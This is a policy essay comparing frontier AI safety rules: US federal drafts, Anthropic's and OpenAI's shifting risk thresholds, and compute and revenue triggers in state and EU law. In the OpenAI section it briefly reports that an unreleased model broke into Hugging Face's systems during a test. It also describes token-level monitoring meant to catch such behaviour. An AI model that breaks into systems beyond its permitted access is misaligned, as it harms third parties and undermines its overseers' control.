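Federal law could replace much of what the states have written, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the midterm elections. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again, so the 2026 proposals are most useful as evidence of which layers national politicians are willing to reconsider.

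The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers above California's revenue threshold to publish frameworks, and would define catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures. This would make the states' problem framing national, along with much of their architecture. But the draft would reopen the question of who judges compliance, because leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

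A Senate draft would change the architecture more deeply. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September and had published no text. The details here come from a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Publishing a framework and following it would no longer be enough to comply. But release would still be the decisive moment, and the law would still be aimed at catastrophic harms.

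Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Thune negotiations and published her own principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under these principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write safety standards and update them as risks changed. Government and outside experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Cantwell's plan would move many parameters from companies to NIST and reopen the questions of when duties apply and who judges. Her principles treat children's use of AI and automated decisions about people's lives separately from the standards for frontier models.

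All three proposals would reopen some of the architecture but keep catastrophe as the reason for regulating frontier models. This is consistent with framing being the hardest layer to change, but also with most legislators simply agreeing with the framing, and the proposals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What preemption would do to rival designs

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Supporters see this as the way to end a costly patchwork of state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a single statute that displaces state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll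 Call that the draft would turn the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum.

The toy example with six jurisdictions shows why both sides have a point. Under preemption, no state would have to switch alone, because Congress could move every state to a better rule on the same day. But with only one rule in operation, it would be harder to find out that another was better. Several ideas in the federal draft came from states that had tried something different. For instance, its system of independent verification organizations follows laws that CSIS says Virginia and Connecticut had recently passed.

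The patchwork of state laws is also a less serious problem for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three state laws already work much like a national standard. Preemption therefore saves developers less work here, and it mainly removes states' freedom to depart from the common design, as Illinois did with audits.

The wording of a preemption clause could also favor one kind of architecture. The House draft would leave states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI models. States would have a much weaker legal case for regulating what companies do internally before release, because a court could easily regard that as regulating development. For three years, state experiments would probably focus on what happens after release, even if experiments with pre-release rules would be more useful.

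A federal definition of covered models or developers would also influence California's, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended updates with any federal definition that is consistent with the statute's purposes. Cities in California and Illinois could not offer an alternative, since SB 53 bars new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

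When the three-year limit expired, states would formally regain the freedom to set their own rules. By then, developers would have trained staff, hired auditors and designed their reports around the federal rules. Supporters of a different design would have to persuade their state legislature to impose a second system on companies that had just paid for the first.

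## Thresholds and evaluation lists

In September and October 2023, Anthropic and the White House each set a threshold for dangerous AI with very little evidence to guide them. Anthropic chose a level of skill at autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help, while the White House chose 10^26 operations of computing power. Both intended their thresholds to be temporary. Anthropic dropped its threshold thirteen months later, but the White House's is now law in three states, even though the executive order that introduced it is no longer in force.

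Theories of policy change suggest that parameters such as thresholds and lists of tests should be revised frequently. Anthropic has revised its parameters frequently, but the 10^26 compute threshold has seldom changed.

### Anthropic's moving thresholds

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024. Anthropic had wanted some trigger in place while it worked out what the threats were, but it later decided that the level it had chosen did not call for stronger safeguards. At the checkpoint, the company would instead test a model further and speed up its preparations.

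In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can do AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. It has since rewritten that threshold four times.

| Date | Version | What would cross the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A system that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two separate levels: doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress |
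| February 2026 | 3.0 | One level: a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same doubling, now clearly about AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling that also beats the fastest past progress |

The April change fixed an ambiguity in the February wording, which could mean that AI tools double either what each researcher gets done or progress itself. Doubling the first doesn't necessarily double the second. Anthropic credits readers with noticing the ambiguity, and it published the correction about five weeks after the original.

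Doubling the pace of progress is also a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July change excluded cases in which AI only restores an earlier pace of progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year, and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains would now take one year (3 × 3 = 9), but the field would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. The pace must now be double both what the company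 would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

So far this seems to support the skeptics' case against lock-in, because people found mistakes in a number and the company fixed them within months.

The February merger is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The company would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like.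 Version 3.0 of the policy removed the level two weeks later.

An outsider could reasonably suspect that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was about to cross it. However, the company had already promised sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that announcement. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models in a position to sabotage safety work. Much of the analysis therefore continued, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable. I don't think the public record establishes why Anthropic made the change, but it does show that a threshold that is easy to correct is also easy to remove when that suits the company.

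The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changed in May. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it covered significant help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, if their weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's. The revised threshold requires more ability from the model but less harm, so it isn't clear whether a given model would cross it sooner or later than before.

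### Tests that left the policy altogether

Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in its policy because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The 2023 version named the evaluations, but since October 2024 the company has instead had to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests it thinks best. Before that change, it had already replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones, which one reading of the policy would have forbidden without an amendment.

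Anthropic also replaced two figures in its first policy with general requirements. One put the effort to draw out a model's full abilities at 1 percent of computing power. The other was a sixfold safety margin, so that a model that passed its tests could grow considerably before it became dangerous. In one area, Anthropic's tests were not designed to establish that margin, and the company concluded that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence.

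Anthropic kept a fixed testing interval but lengthened it. The company originally had to run its full tests after every three months of improvements to a model, or sooner if the model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency.) In 2024 it finished one round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months. It said the short interval had made teams test often rather than well. That seems plausible, since excusing a three-day delay would not have required three extra months. The drawback is that a model can now change more between full rounds of testing.

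Each of these edits is defensible, but most of them move the policy in the same direction, from figures that an outsider could check toward the company's judgment. Howlett and Cashore's argument that direction matters more than size applies here. Anthropic was able to report its late tests and missing margin because the 2023 policy set a deadline and a figure. Once a rule depends on judgment, a company can apply it more or less strictly without editing the text, so the change will not appear in a changelog.

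### The same threshold with a different consequence

A capability threshold does nothing by itself. In an if-then policy, it is the "if", and the safeguard is the "then".

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, it ran the full tests and had to show that the model was still well below each threshold. If it couldn't show this for a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold, which meant applying the next set of safeguards and testing for the next threshold. Anthropic described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would keep the risk acceptable. This implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready.

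Version 3.0 kept the thresholds but split the responses they trigger into two lists. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and the other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, though it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If AI research accelerated dramatically, the old policy required at least enough security to stop state-level hackers from stealing a model's weights. Security of roughly that standard is now on the industry list.

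Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the clause dates back to 2023 and at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged behind, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In those two situations, it still promises to delay development if necessary.

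Version 3.1 added a reminder that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit. It always could, and the old policy had attracted attention because it seemed to make pausing obligatory.

The AI research threshold soon provided an example of how the change worked in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed". On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on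 its expectations for future models, as the policy allows, rather than on observations of current ones.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. The policy requires a pause only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. Under version 2.2, a similar finding about a model would have triggered a requirement for much stronger security, though the comparison is inexact because the November finding concerns models that may not exist yet. The measure itself had hardly changed. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic was already using two years of progress in one year to interpret the upper threshold of its old policy.

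The threshold's wording went through a series of clarifications, and tracking only those would miss a much larger change in its consequences. That change was to the architecture, and it was no harder to make than the clarifications. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose any amendment, whether to a footnote or to a promise to stop, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

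Anthropic may soon add a policy on how fast AI development proceeds, separate from the safeguards for any particular model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company proposed this policy in its October roadmap.

### OpenAI reached its top threshold before finishing its rewrite

OpenAI has rewritten its framework less often. The December 2023 version graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each area. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) kept only "High" and "Critical", because the lower two grades had no practical role in the company's work. Outsiders lost a way to see a model approaching High, but the main if-then rules for High and Critical stayed in place.

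Under the Critical rule, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's upcoming model Astra reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack abilities before OpenAI had replaced its 2025 framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later it announced a rewrite of the framework. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold but still pointed readers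 to the 2025 framework.

The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and release, but is not a new edition of the framework.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the document dates back to 2023. Yet OpenAI had issued a heavily edited version in April 2025. The likeliest explanation is that the 2025 edition changed the grades and the list of risks but left the basic design alone. If so, OpenAI's first big revision fits the expected pattern of shallow layers changing first. The company reconsidered the rest only after a model reached the top of the scale.

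The old threshold did have some effect. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was meant to prepare models for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many Astra projects had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, so the company decides both when the rule applies and what will end the halt.

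OpenAI's practices also changed faster than its written rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word) a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, and OpenAI made it mandatory for its most capable training runs before it had finished rewriting the rules. A document's age can therefore understate or overstate how much has recently changed.

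OpenAI would call self-improvement Critical if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept this up for several months, or if there were a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. Each company can revise its threshold so freely partly because it doesn't have to persuade the other first, and because a developer gains little from having the same threshold as a rival. In the toy example with six jurisdictions, this means *c* is close to zero.

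### How a temporary number got into state law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to define which AI models developers would have to report to the government, and to keep that definition up to date. Until it did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so that threshold would first apply to the next generation of models.

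In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that also used the 10^26 threshold, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Executive orders are among the easiest federal rules to revoke.

By then California legislators had already used its compute threshold in SB 1047, which they passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have let a state agency replace the compute threshold from 2027 and would have adjusted the cost threshold for inflation. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it focused too much on the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept 10^26, dropped the training cost test, and placed its heavier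 duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under SB 53, a state agency must advise the legislature about the compute threshold but can't change it, so any change needs a new law.

New York's original bill also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. The later amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test but kept the 10^26 threshold. Illinois then adopted the same two tests.

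Legislators kept the compute threshold even as they changed the financial test, the deadlines and the fines. One reason may be that the threshold defines a "frontier model", and other parts of each law depend on that definition. A shared definition also saves work, since companies would have had to keep a separate list of models for New York if it had chosen 10^25.

There is a duller explanation, which is that the number may not matter enough to argue about. A company has the heaviest duties only if it passes both the compute test and the revenue test, and moving the compute threshold might barely change the list of companies that pass both. The laws are also very new, so their authors have had little time to regret the choice. (Whether training compute is a good trigger in the first place is a separate problem.)

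The 10^26 threshold is therefore a good example of path dependence but only a possible example of lock-in. An early choice clearly shaped the later ones, but nobody has yet shown that legislators want a different number and are keeping this one because switching would be too difficult. The Department of Technology's first review of the definition could test this. The case for lock-in will be much stronger if the department recommends a new threshold, companies and officials agree, and the legislature still keeps the old one to match other states.

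### Europe's lower and more adjustable number

European negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which trigger the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

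Under the Act, the Commission can amend the threshold, for example to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission kept it at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines for developers, and CSIS found in June 2026 that the threshold was still lower than the American one.

The law was meant for a handful of exceptional systems, but it has come to cover dozens without anyone editing it. When negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold, GPT-4 was one of very few models that probably exceeded it. By June 2025, the research organization Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The number of models ever trained above a fixed threshold cannot fall, so today's total is at least that high, although companies may have withdrawn some of the models from sale.

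If the computing power used in the largest training runs triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, it grows tenfold in about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). The American threshold is ten times the European one, so at that rate a leading developer's models would reach it roughly two years after they reached the European one.

### A cash threshold and a merger threshold

An older US law shows how a threshold's effect can change while the number stays the same. In 1970 Congress told banks to report large cash transactions and let the Treasury decide how large. The Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972 and kept that figure for more than fifty years. Prices rose about sevenfold over that time, so banks now report many transactions that, adjusted for inflation, would have fallen below the threshold in 1972.

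The Treasury could have raised the threshold by regulation, without asking Congress, but some of those affected didn't want it to. As in Pierson's account of vetoes, the old rule suited them. Investigators benefit from having more reports, while banks bear most of the cost.

U.S. merger law, by contrast, now adjusts its main threshold automatically. Since the 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government first. The main threshold for notification stayed at $15 million for more than two decades. In 2000, Congress raised it to $50 million and required yearly adjustments in line with the size of the economy, starting in 2005. By 2025, it had reached $126.4 million. It fell slightly in 2010 and 2021, after recessions, and politicians would probably not have spent time on changes that small.

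Legislators could not simply copy this for AI, because it isn't clear which way a compute threshold should move. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. A legislature that wanted to cover only the very largest models would triple the threshold every year, taking it from 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^27 after three years. One that wanted to cover every model as capable as a 10^26 model was at the start would cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, taking it to about 3.7 × 10^24. These results differ by a factor of 729, so legislators would have to decide what the threshold is for before writing an automatic formula. Merger law can also use official statistics on the size of the economy, whereas AI developers often keep their training compute secret.

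### Whether layer or instrument predicts change

The layer does not appear to be the better predictor of how often a rule changes. Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold four times in 21 months, while legislators have carried the 10^26 threshold, which belongs to the same layer, unchanged from one text to the next for three years. Anthropic's pause commitment belonged to a deeper layer than either threshold, yet the company removed it in a single revision.

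Whether a provision sits in a company policy or a statute predicts lock-in better than whether it is a parameter or part of the architecture. Companies have changed both parameters and architecture in their policies, because the same few people can alter either, while changing even a single number in state law requires a vote. The comparison is somewhat skewed, though, since companies have had three years to revise their policies and SB 53 has been in force for less than one.

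The older laws also show that the type of legal instrument does not always predict lock-in. The cash threshold was set by a regulation that an agency could have changed on its own, yet it stayed the same for half a century. The merger threshold is set by a statute, which is much harder to amend, yet it now changes every year. By default, the merger threshold changes unless Congress stops it, whereas the cash threshold stayed the same unless the Treasury acted.

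By that standard, SB 53 is closer to the cash rule, because its threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature passes a new law. But the yearly review makes it harder for legislators to forget about it.

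## Rules triggered by individual models

SB 53 imposes no duties on a company until it trains, or begins to train, a model that passes the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. This is a model-level trigger, and it would remain one if California changed the number. An entity-based trigger would instead depend on a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on research. The choice between these triggers is part of a law's architecture, so theories of policy change suggest that it should be harder to revise than the number.

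### How one model brings a company under the law

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, coverage takes four steps.

1. A model meets the definition of a "frontier model". It must be a general-purpose model, and its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
2. The company that trained it becomes a "frontier developer". A company that has only begun training also qualifies if it intends to use that much computing power.
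3. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer".
4. Duties apply. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also write and follow a framework, and add summaries of their risk assessments to each release report.

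The revenue test also determines whom the state can fine, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A startup with $50 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but the attorney general could not seek these penalties if the startup failed to do so.

The release report is the only duty triggered by an individual model. The framework, the incident reports and the ban on false statements are continuing duties of the company, though they mostly concern its frontier models. The definition of "frontier model" therefore determines both which companies the law covers and which of their models most of the duties concern.

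New York and Illinois work the same way. The EU AI Act has no revenue test, so a model above 10^25 operations can bring a developer of any size under the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria that include the number of users.

### The case for looking at the company instead

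A compute threshold makes most sense if a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is no longer a safe assumption. A model can now do better by working longer on each question, which uses computing power after training (inference compute). Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively little computing power. Developers also connect models to other software and to each other, and a hundred small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large one.

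Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It could beat many frontier models at coding and math, but it almost certainly fell below that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact figure. A model like o1-mini would probably fall outside most of SB 53 as well. That law covers OpenAI, but the framework and release reports it requires need only address the company's frontier models.

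Training compute is also hard to define. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder cases, such as whether to count computing power that another model used to write training data, work repeated after a crash, or learning that continues after a model's release.

Suppose a final training run takes 7 × 10^25 operations, another model uses 2 × 10^25 to write data for it, and a crash forces the developer to repeat work that took 1.5 × 10^25. Counting everything gives 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Leaving out either the synthetic data or the repeated work brings the total below it. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether the model is a frontier model.

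Companies that adapt other people's models raise a similar problem. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which heavily uses Qwen, a family of Alibaba models that anyone can download. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the computing power used to train the original model counted toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb might become a frontier developer. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much it used, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure.

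SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", which may exclude Airbnb. But that reading would also exclude a company that built a very capable product on someone else's model. Curl would count the computing power used in the original training but limit the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business, in effect adding an entity test.

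Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating dangerous abilities directly because researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and because such abilities may appear partway through training, when they are hardest to assess. A law of this kind would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties.

They offer sample wording for an entity-based trigger instead, which would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this with US regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight when another part of the firm fails. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts from the product, but a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

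An entity-based law could deal with dangers that no single model creates, such as a company letting a foreign government steal a powerful training method. It could also avoid the question of when a modified model counts as new. A company would report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in any of its models, and would file extra reports for especially risky decisions.

### If training scale matters less

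*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why legislators found compute thresholds attractive. For several years, the main way to improve a model was to use more data and computing power in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining on that scale needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which governments could track. Researchers could also predict roughly how much a larger run would improve a model, and only a few rich companies could pay for one.

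If progress came mainly from other methods, regulators would lose much of this help. In Europe, the AI Office could in theory rely on capability tests and designation decisions rather than the compute threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the law's word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited staff needs a simple way to decide where to look.

When Caputo wrote, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. The link between compute and ability seems to have weakened since then, but it still exists. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a collaboration with writers from a Google DeepMind newsletter, still calls pretraining compute a primary driver of capabilities. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, but developers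 now rely much more on other methods.

Caputo's scenario is also a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan. If new methods let many smaller companies build frontier models, a test based on $1 billion of spending would miss them. An entity-based trigger works well only when large companies are the ones that find new ways to make dangerous models.

### What compute thresholds still do well

A company can estimate how much computing power a training run will need before the run starts, so it can know whether the law will apply. *Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the research organization GovAI, adds that outsiders can verify the figure. It argues that compute is currently the most suitable way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, which is a weaker claim than that every model above the threshold is dangerous.

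Compute thresholds also spare small firms automatically, because the largest training runs are expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without them, frontier rules would be too burdensome to be practical and would punish startups. This is a good argument against regulating every model, but a weaker one against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since a high spending threshold would also spare startups.

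Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops held in 2023, thought compute could be a useful part of a definition but would not be enough on its own, because AI methods would change and companies would look for ways to reduce their totals. They compared such reductions to splitting a large cash payment into smaller ones to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. Workshop participants considered combining compute with benchmark scores, development costs or the number of people using a model.

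How much the errors matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Ball had earlier written, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that a compute threshold was fine for getting the leading companies to talk to the government, but not for rules that impose real costs on developers. SB 53 falls between the two. It mostly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model wastes some staff time. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because California hopes to learn about danger through disclosure.

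### Who each test would catch

Entity-based triggers have their own gaps. A small company might build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. A large company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about this, because courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there would be few frontier companies to watch. SB 53 similarly adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own.

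Research spending is also hard to define in some of the same ways as training compute. Officials would have to decide, for example, how to divide the cost of chips that a company uses both for research and for serving customers.

The table applies four possible tests to five invented developers. The thresholds are 10^26 operations, $500 million in yearly revenue and $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

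| Developer | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Compute or spending | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab: 3 × 10^26 operations, $5 billion revenue, $4 billion research | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded startup: 2 × 10^26, $50 million, $1.5 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company with efficient models: 8 × 10^25, $20 billion, $3 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
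| Later entrant using cheaper chips: 2 × 10^26, $40 million, $200 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small lab with one dangerous model: 10^24, $20 million, $30 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

California uses both compute and revenue to decide who faces its heaviest duties, and this combined test produces the shortest list. The well-funded startup escapes those duties because its money comes from investors rather than customers, so a revenue test is a poor substitute for the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The later entrant stays covered if the legislature adds a spending test and makes meeting either that or the compute test enough, but it drops out if spending replaces compute.

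### What California would have to rewrite

Four sections of SB 53 set the rules on publication, incidents, reviews and penalties, and a fifth protects employees who report dangers. Together they contain 32 lettered subdivisions. The table counts how many use the term "frontier developer" or "large frontier developer", and how many use "frontier model".

| Part of SB 53 | Subdivisions | Name a developer | Name a frontier model |
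|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, reports and false statements | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Incident reporting | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Yearly reviews and reports by the state | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Penalties | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Employee protections | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 23 | 8 |

All 23 subdivisions in the developer column depend on the compute threshold, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model. The count misleadingly makes SB 53 look like a law about companies, since all eight subdivisions that mention a frontier model also mention a developer.

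Changing the number would still be simple. The figure 10^26 appears once, in the definition of "frontier model", and the rest of the law uses that definition. The $500 million figure also appears once.

Replacing the trigger with Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would take more work. The legislature would have to:

- rewrite the definition of "frontier developer" so that it refers to spending;
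- define which research spending counts;
- redefine "frontier model", since a company whose models were all below 10^26 would otherwise have to write a framework that applied to none of them;
- decide which models need a release report, because a definition that took in all of a company's general-purpose models would require one for even the most minor;
- decide whether to keep a separate revenue test for large developers;
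- revise the instructions for the yearly review of these definitions, and remove a clause about models below the threshold if it no longer had any purpose.

That is about half a dozen changes rather than 23, because most subdivisions would take on the new meaning without any edit. Changing many rules through one shared definition takes little drafting, but it may take a lot of persuasion, because a single edit changes every company's position at once. The wording of SB 53 therefore does little to prevent a new trigger, and any lock-in would have to come from something else.

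In the yearly review, the Department of Technology could propose a different trigger. But the law requires the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know early whether it is covered. Those are the main strengths of a compute threshold. A spending test would be harder to verify, because outsiders can't easily check how much of a company's research budget goes to AI.

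*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. This prediction of path dependence is reasonable if companies build their compliance systems around that initial choice.

### Adding a test and replacing one

Legislators have often changed the tests that accompany the compute threshold. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered a model if it exceeded 10^26 operations or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model of that size from 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and required models to meet the $100 million cost test as well as the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the two tests had opposite effects.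 The performance test brought in capable models that had needed little computing power, while the cost test removed large models that had become cheap to train.

California and New York later switched from a test based on training cost to one based on company revenue. Legislators have thus added and replaced secondary tests within about two years while keeping the compute threshold.

Lawmakers can therefore add to this part of the framework, but so far they have mostly narrowed it. Three broader provisions were removed before they could take effect. SB 1047 lost its performance test. An early version of SB 53 covered models below the compute threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. New York's original act covered distilled models, small models that learn by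 imitating larger ones. Maldonado (2026), in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that New York gave up this provision when it adopted California's language.

The pattern has a political explanation. Adding a test with "and" means the law covers fewer companies, which pleases its opponents. Adding one with "or" brings in new companies, which will probably object. This is ordinary bargaining rather than lock-in, because the companies that resisted broader coverage got the narrower rule they wanted.

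The present hybrid laws address only half of the case against compute thresholds. They deal fairly well with the problem of covering too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but the revenue test will keep the heaviest duties away from smaller developers. Adding a second requirement cannot bring in a model like o1-mini, which fails the compute test.

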